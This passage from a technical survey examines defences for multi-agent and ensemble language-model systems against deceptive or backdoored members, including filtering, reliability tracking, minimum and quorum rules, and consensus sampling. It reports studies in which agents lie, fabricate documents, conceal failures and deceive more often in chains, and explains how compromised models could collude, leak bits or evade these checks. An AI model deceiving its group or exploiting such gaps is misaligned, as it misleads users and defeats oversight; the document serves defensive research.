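| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 94% | 90% | 50.2% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | 80% | 77% | Not applicable |
| No deceptive agent | 92% | 97% | 95% | 49.2% |

The filter that needed the least compute did as well as the method with eight aggregator runs. In the worst case it restored accuracy to 82%, ten points below the truthful system. On AlpacaEval, both filters recovered the full score. Telling the aggregator about the groups helped much less than removing the smaller one, which suggests that the aggregator uses a warning poorly when the misleading text is still in its input.

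The case for Dropout & Vote rests on a short calculation. Three of the seven selections leave out the deceptive agent, and suppose these always give the right answer. The deceptive draft alone always gives the wrong one. The other three selections mix deceptive and truthful drafts, and the vote is correct if at least one of them comes out right. If each goes wrong independently with probability p, the vote succeeds with probability

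1 − p³.

With p at one half, roughly the worst-case deception success rate, accuracy would be 87.5%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. One reason for the gap is that truthful drafts alone did not always produce the right answer. The mixed selections also share a deceptive draft, so they are likely to fail on the same questions, and a deceptive draft probably has more influence in a pair than among three.

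All the methods assume that most of the drafts are truthful. If two of three second-layer agents promote the same falsehood, Cluster & Filter discards the honest draft and leaves the aggregator with two deceptive ones, which is worse than having no defence. Even a truthful majority in the last layer is not enough. When three first-layer agents were opposers, every second-layer agent was truthful, so a filter there would have had no deceptive agent to remove.

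The filters also assume that the truthful drafts resemble one another. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist can be the outlier because it saw evidence the others did not. If only C has the page listing an anti-inflammatory in the user's cold tablets, a similarity filter would discard C's warning. A filter that sorts three drafts into two groups normally discards one draft for every question, even when nobody is lying.

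Honest members can also share an error. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that repeated samples from one model differ mostly in surface behaviour, and that groups drawn from different model families also behave alike. A majority of such models may agree on a mistake, and a filter would then remove the one draft that disagrees and keep the mistake.

### Later tests with other designs

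*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) replaced one of three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A system that learns which agents should communicate fell 2.9 points in accuracy, from 92.9% to 90.0%. A debate between the agents fell 8.6 points, and two other designs fell 10.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes teams that discussed how to rank supplies for survival on the Moon or at sea. One saboteur, given the worst possible ranking, did little damage. The proposed explanation is that discussion dilutes any unusual view, including an expert's. This protects the team from sabotage but also reduces the benefit of having specialists.

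The damage is much greater when the last model receives only one report. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a store of files and asked AI systems 180 questions about the files. None of the agents had instructions to deceive. In the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 either searched the files itself or delegated the search to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, and answered from Haiku's report.

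With the most elaborate forgery, Opus gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and to 75 when it relied on Haiku's reports. Replacing Haiku with a second copy of Opus reduced the 75 to zero, so delegation alone was not the cause. When Opus read the file, it always noticed that the forged record lacked a proper source, but only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports included this information. Opus gave the forged answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report left it out and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it, so some of the errors were Opus's own.

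Wang and Mannby's conclusion that the weakest agent determines the safety of such a system is stronger than their figures support. Haiku alone accepted this forgery 136 times, so the combined system was considerably safer than its weaker member, though much less safe than Opus alone. With a subtler forgery, the system failed almost as often as the weaker member, 20 times against 22. In a separate simulation, five aggregators that were almost never unsafe by themselves repeated a corrupted sub-agent's error in 751 of 757 trials.

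In these tests, as in the reading test, the aggregator does not see the evidence. Giving it the passage, the files or a calculator would let it check a claim instead of judging how persuasive the claim sounds, but would also give the most expensive model more text to process.

### Newer defences

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose a rule called SecMAS that selects one answer instead of merging them all. It compares the meanings of the answers and returns the one most similar to a sufficiently large subset of the others. It withstood every attack they tried, including attacks designed with knowledge of the rule, and they prove bounds on how far an attacker can move the result. The rule still needs an honest majority whose answers resemble one another. Because it returns a single member's text, it also loses whatever a good aggregator would have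 added.

Other defences track each agent's reliability over time. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes agents that adjust their trust in one another according to past performance, and finds that enlarging a group from four to eight agents generally weakens a single attacker. In a coding test in *AEP* (2026), 40% of the agents returned corrupted results. A system that learned which agents to avoid lost 3.5% of its normalised score, and by the end it no longer contacted any malicious agents. A system that broadcast requests to many agents and filtered messages with a separate safety model lost 35%. An agent that behaved well for a long time and deceived only on an important request would be harder to catch by tracking reliability.

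Deception can also make a system less certain. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports that, with one malicious debater, wrong answers to school mathematics problems still came with far more uncertainty than right ones, with average uncertainty differing by 2.2 to 3.5 standard deviations. An operator could use this uncertainty to decide when to withhold an answer or call in a person, even without knowing which agent had lied.

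### Deception on instruction and without it

The experiments by Wolf and colleagues show what a compromised member can do, but not how often a model would deceive its group unprompted. An attacker could compromise a member by supplying a tampered model or altering an agent's prompt, which is easier when outsiders can contribute agents. The models date from 2024, and the deceptive agent lied on every question and did not adapt its text to the defences. A current aggregator might resist deception better, but a current deceptive agent might also write more convincing drafts.

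The promoters show that a blended system can fail badly without any intent to deceive. They sincerely argued for an answer they had been given as correct, so they stand in for an honest agent with bad information. One promoter did little harm with the full passage and Llama 70B as the aggregator, but one that ignored the other drafts reduced accuracy to 70.2% with a split passage and Mixtral as the aggregator.

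In newer tests, models also deceived without being directly instructed to. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles, such as a broken tool, and found that they guessed, concealed failures and even fabricated documents. Prompts meant to prevent this had limited effect. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested models up to GPT-6 Astra under pressure and found that, for most of them, falsification was the most common form of deception. A falsified report could enter a mixture-of-agents as an ordinary draft.

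Working in a group may make models more likely to deceive. *When Agents Collude* (2026) compared seven models working alone and in a chain of agents, with 2,000 runs per model in each setting. Every model reported deceptively more often in the chain. Additional honesty training reduced persistent deception in the chain for six of the seven.

An operator can't choose trustworthy members by brand alone. In the game in *Four Bridges* (2026), one informed agent could warn the others about a deadly room. Claude models deceived the others in 59% to 100% of runs and GPT models in 6% to 90%, depending on the version. In 94% of all runs, at least one uninformed agent entered the room. That rate was similar whether the informed agent deceived the others or warned them honestly but incompletely, and only full disclosure changed it.

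## Rules that require several models to agree

Aggregators and clustering defences use only the text of the drafts. Other rules are based on how likely each model was to write an answer, regardless of how convincing it is. The system rarely or never returns an answer that only one model would have given. Its safety can then depend on its better members, even when one member is very dangerous.

### From a partial veto to a strict one

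The logarithmic pool partly requires agreement, through its veto effect. A very small probability is only a partial veto, because the exponents weaken it. With three equally weighted members, if one lowers its probability for an answer by a factor of a million, the answer's score before rescaling falls only by a factor of 100, the cube root of a million.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, describe the same weakness from the opposite direction. Suppose two models give a bad answer the same small probability, and tampering then raises it a hundredfold in one of them. An equal-weight linear pool passes on a 50-fold increase, and the logarithmic pool at least a tenfold one. The minimum rule is stricter. It scores each answer by the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales:

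P(y) = min(p₁(y), …, pₙ(y)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of these minimums over all answers. Before rescaling, no tampering with one model can lift an answer's score above the other model's probability.

On the warfarin question, A and B have a harm probability of 0.001 and C has one of 0.9, so the minimums are 0.001 for harmful answers and 0.1 for harmless ones. The rule gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001 ÷ 0.101, or 0.0099, about half the logarithmic pool's 0.020. That is still ten times as high as for A or B alone, because C's low probability for harmless answers limits their minimum to 0.1, and rescaling the two minimums to sum to 1 multiplies both by about ten.

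### Limiting copies of protected text

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) used both rules in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* to limit how often a model reproduces copyrighted work. They split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, then train a model on each half. One of the two models has therefore never seen a given work and is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long passage from it. They call a combined model near access-free if it is at most a fixed factor more likely to produce any given output than the model that never saw the work.

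The minimum rule meets this standard with a factor of 1 ÷ Z. If q is the model without access, the minimum is at most q(y), so P(y) is at most q(y) ÷ Z. Summing this bound over every output that closely resembles the work limits the chance of copying it. Z measures the overlap between the two models and runs from 0, when they never give the same output, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time and otherwise draws from a shared distribution. The combined model never reproduces either work, and Z is 0.5, so no output is more than twice as likely as under the model without access. The logarithmic pool gives the same result here, but in general its bound covers only an average over outputs and needs a further assumption to limit copying.

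Vyas and colleagues trained an image generator on data in which copies of two pictures made up about 2%. A related method, which discards any image that is far more likely under the full model than under one of the half-models, rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of the 2,000 it kept was a copy. The formal guarantee was much weaker, since it allowed a copy to be up to about 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as it would be by coincidence. The researchers estimate the chance of producing a particular picture by coincidence at around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the guarantee still rules out exact copies, but it gives little assurance against close imitations.

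Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can still allow word-for-word copying. A user can extract a little of the training data with each prompt and eventually reconstruct all of it, however small the permitted factor. With the minimum rule, one prompt can be enough. Suppose training stores each work under a summary of its ideas, and the model recites the work when a prompt matches the summary. The model trained on the work then gives its text a probability of 1, while the other model gives it, say, 10⁻⁵⁰. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁵⁰ for this text and zero for every other output, so rescaling raises the text's probability to 1. The bound still holds, but a factor of 10⁵⁰ is too large to prevent copying.

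Cohen also reports a legal objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that it is no defence to say one would otherwise have copied the work from elsewhere.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues avoid the rescaling problem by letting the system abstain, meaning that it gives no answer. Their method, consensus sampling, takes k models, an assumed number s of safe ones and a maximum number of rounds R. The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe. Each round has three steps:

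1. The system picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes an answer y.
2. All k models compute the probability that they would have given y.
3. The system returns y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k. Otherwise it discards y.

If R rounds pass without an accepted answer, the system abstains.

The safety bound takes only a few lines to derive. The chance that a round proposes y is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio cancels that average, so the chance that a round returns y is

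g(y) = the average of the s lowest probabilities for y.

Now take any s of the models. For every answer, the s lowest probabilities average no more than the probabilities from these s models. Summing over the harmful answers, the chance that a round returns one of them is at most the average harm probability of the chosen models. There are at most R rounds, so

harm probability of the system ≤ R × average harm probability of any s members.

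Since this bound holds for any s members, it holds for the safest s, however the remaining models behave. Each round returns an answer with probability Z, now the sum of g(y) over all answers, so the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Kalai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is optimal, in that any other rule either abstains more often or allows a larger worst-case increase in risk over some group of s members.

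The bound holds for every possible set of harmful answers, and it also limits what a compromised model can do. The result is the same as if the s safe models had written R answers and an attacker who controlled all the other models could only choose which answer the user sees, or block them all. With R = 3, the attacker has four options, enough to leak two bits of information per request, and these bits add up over repeated requests.

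### The warfarin question again

With s = 2 and R = 1, the two lowest probabilities of a harmful answer are both 0.001, so the system gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001. The two lowest for a harmless answer are 0.1 and 0.999, which average 0.5495, so the system gives a harmless answer about 55% of the time and abstains about 45% of the time. When C proposes a harmful answer, the system accepts it with probability 0.001 ÷ 0.3007, or about one time in 300.

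| Assumed safe models (s) | Rounds (R) | Harm probability | Abstains | Harmful share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0010 | 90% | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.0065 | 34% | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0010 | 45% | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0018 | 0.03% | 0.0018 |
| 3 | Any | 0.301 | Never | 0.301 |

With s = 2 and ten rounds, the system almost never abstains, and the harm probability stays far below the bound of 0.010 because the system usually accepts an answer within two rounds. Assuming only one safe model makes the answers worse here, although it may seem more cautious, because C can then veto harmless answers by itself and a larger share of the remaining answers is harmful. Assuming that all three are safe turns the method into the linear pool.

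### How many members are safe

The bound is relative to the safest s members, so it guarantees little if they are not very safe. If B also had a harm probability of 0.9, the system with s = 2 would give a harmful answer with probability 0.45 in a single round. In a talk about his and his colleagues' work, Adam Kalai suggested that attackers might get past the refusals of today's models about 5% of the time. At that rate, the bound for ten rounds would be 50%.

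The method suits harms that a sound model would almost never cause, such as planting a hidden flaw in a program. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models to get it past the system. An attacker who uses a prompt to defeat refusals doesn't have to tamper with any model beforehand, and the same prompt often works on many models.

Narang and colleagues combined four language models and varied how many of them had learned to give dangerous medical advice. Their quorum rule scores each token by the third-highest of the four probabilities, so a token needs support from three models. The system gave bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one bad model, 13 with two and 36 with three. Two bad models are too few to form a quorum, but they can still do damage because the rule rescales the scores at every token.

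### How much safe models overlap

The 45% figure comes from counting all harmless answers as one. Suppose instead that A nearly always replies "no" and B nearly always replies "ask your pharmacist". Using the earlier probabilities, A and B each give their usual reply with probability 0.989 and the other safe reply with probability 0.010, while C gives each with probability 0.05. The two lowest probabilities for each safe reply are then 0.010 and 0.05, which average 0.03. The harm probability for one round is still 0.001, but the system abstains 94% of the time because the rule compares only wordings, even though A and B agree that the combination is dangerous. Reducing abstention below 5% would take 48 rounds and raise the harm probability to about 0.016.

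Long answers make this much worse, because small differences in style multiply over hundreds of tokens. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may have very little overlap. Their image experiment avoids the problem because two of its three sources were the same image model. The third hid a 67-bit number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. For two identical safe sources and a third that shares nothing with them, the formula predicts a fall from 50% to 6% over the same rounds, so the results confirm the formula on a small sample but don't show how much independently built models overlap.

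The tests by Narang and colleagues are more realistic. With four fine-tuned versions of one language model, s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, consensus sampling answered only one or two of 80 medical requests. With s = 3 and only one bad model, it answered 78, and one of those answers was bad. This second result makes the method look better than it otherwise might, because the three good models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed. In another test with six models, five of them trained on bad medical advice, it answered 89 of 320 requests with s = 1, and two of the answers were bad.

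Requiring agreement on each token instead of the whole answer greatly reduces abstention. Narang and colleagues trained two models to end every answer with a joke. One model was also trained to begin each answer with the label "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because each model assigned almost no probability to the other's label. The minimum rule, applied token by token, kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced either label.

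However, the guarantee becomes much weaker over a long answer, because the rule rescales at every token and the factors multiply. If the overlap is 0.95 at each of 200 tokens, an answer can be about 28,500 times as likely as under the safest model. In the test with six models, 22 of the 320 answers produced with the minimum rule contained bad advice. A variant that keeps only the changes from the common starting model that all six models share reduced this to five, but the operator must trust the starting model.

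Rules that compare models token by token can also miss agreement when the models use different words. When one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept the joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Letting continuations with similar meanings support one another raised this to 111.

Short, tightly specified answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula, overlap more. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having a small, trusted model write the answer using hints from larger models, so that the drafts come from similar distributions.

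### Whether the probabilities are available and honest

Consensus sampling needs every model's probability for an answer that another model wrote, and many commercial services do not supply these probabilities. Some return only the most likely tokens at each step. When Narang and colleagues applied the minimum rule to two such services, the rule often abstained because the models' lists of likely tokens frequently had no token in common.

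The probabilities also have to be accurate. Suppose C writes a harmful answer, and C's reported probability for it is as tiny as A's and B's. The acceptance ratio is then 1, and the answer reaches the user. C writes a third of the proposals, so the probability of harm would be about 0.3 in a single round. The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities from the model itself rather than rely on figures from a vendor that might be compromised.

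### Shared flaws

Agreement gives no protection when all the members have the same flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of test results and 60% in another, at least about double the baseline. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, so using better models does not remove the problem.

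*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in legal questions, where the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Requiring unanimity helps only when the models tend to make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered only when they all agreed. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they answered 85% of the questions and got 99.5% of those right. On two harder tests, their unanimous answers were right less often, 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

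These are mistakes about facts, so they are weak evidence about hidden sabotage, which there is less reason to expect in several developers' models at once. But an attacker might arrange the agreement. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several data sources could supply the support needed for a harmful behaviour.

### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected answer. If all the rounds fail, it takes the s rejected answers with the highest acceptance ratios, or all of them if there are fewer. It scores each answer by summing the probabilities the models assign it, leaving out the s lowest, and returns the answer with the highest total. This omission prevents a hostile model from blocking a good answer by assigning it a probability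 near zero.

The proof assumes that most models are safe, that their overlap Z is not tiny and that R is large. The harm probability is then at most

R × average harm probability of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback step returns a harmful answer. Nothing in the proof limits ρ, so the guarantee is strong only if (1 − Z)ᴿ is close to zero. In that case, the original method would hardly ever abstain anyway. In the warfarin example with R = 1, there is only one rejected answer to fall back on, so the system always returns the first draft. Its harm probability is 0.301, the same as for the linear pool. With ten rounds the fallback is needed in only 0.03% of cases, and the change costs almost nothing.

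The reported improvement is large, but much of it depends on how abstentions are counted. The "safe rate" is the share of runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so each abstention lowers it. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Setting and method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
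| Safe majority, reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models, but it also returned answers from unsafe ones about twice as often. An operator who would rather get no answer than a harmful one would prefer the original method. But when the unsafe models colluded, they produced more than nine in ten of the answers that the original method gave. The unsafe models were simulated distributions, and the experiments did not test whether any answer was harmful.

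The same paper proposes a version for services that don't expose their models' probabilities, in which each model scores every candidate answer. A dishonest model could misreport these scores as easily as its probabilities.

### What agreement costs

Unlike a router, consensus sampling uses all k models for every request. In each round, one of them writes an answer and all k evaluate it. With s = 2 and no tight limit on rounds, the warfarin question takes 1.8 rounds on average, or nearly two written answers and more than five evaluations. Evaluating a finished text is faster than writing one, because a model can process all the tokens at once, but consensus sampling still takes much more computation than selection.

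The loss of useful answers may matter more. Suppose A gives the right warning about a rare drug interaction with probability 0.9, while B and C give it with probability 0.01. With s = 2, each round returns the warning with probability 0.01. A router that identified the subject and chose A would return it 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a model that is alone in giving a brilliant answer could also be the malicious one. Lowering the number of models that must agree recovers some of these answers. When Narang and colleagues taught the joke to only three of four models, the minimum rule never produced it, but a quorum of three produced it in 104 of 128 answers.

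Abstaining counts as safe under the guarantee, although a person who has already taken both drugs may need an answer quickly. If the system abstained and then passed the question to one of the three models at random, the probability of harm with s = 2 and R = 1 would rise from 0.001 to 0.136, whereas referring the user to a pharmacist would keep it at 0.001.

An operator can avoid most of the running costs by using the group only to produce training data. Narang and colleagues generated answers with their token-by-token rules and trained a single new model on them. In the joke experiment, the new model kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers, compared with 305 for the group, and never used either label. It did less well in the test where five of six models had learned from bad medical advice, giving bad advice in 12 of 320 answers, compared with 5 for the group. Once trained, the new model answers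 alone, so no other model can veto what it writes.
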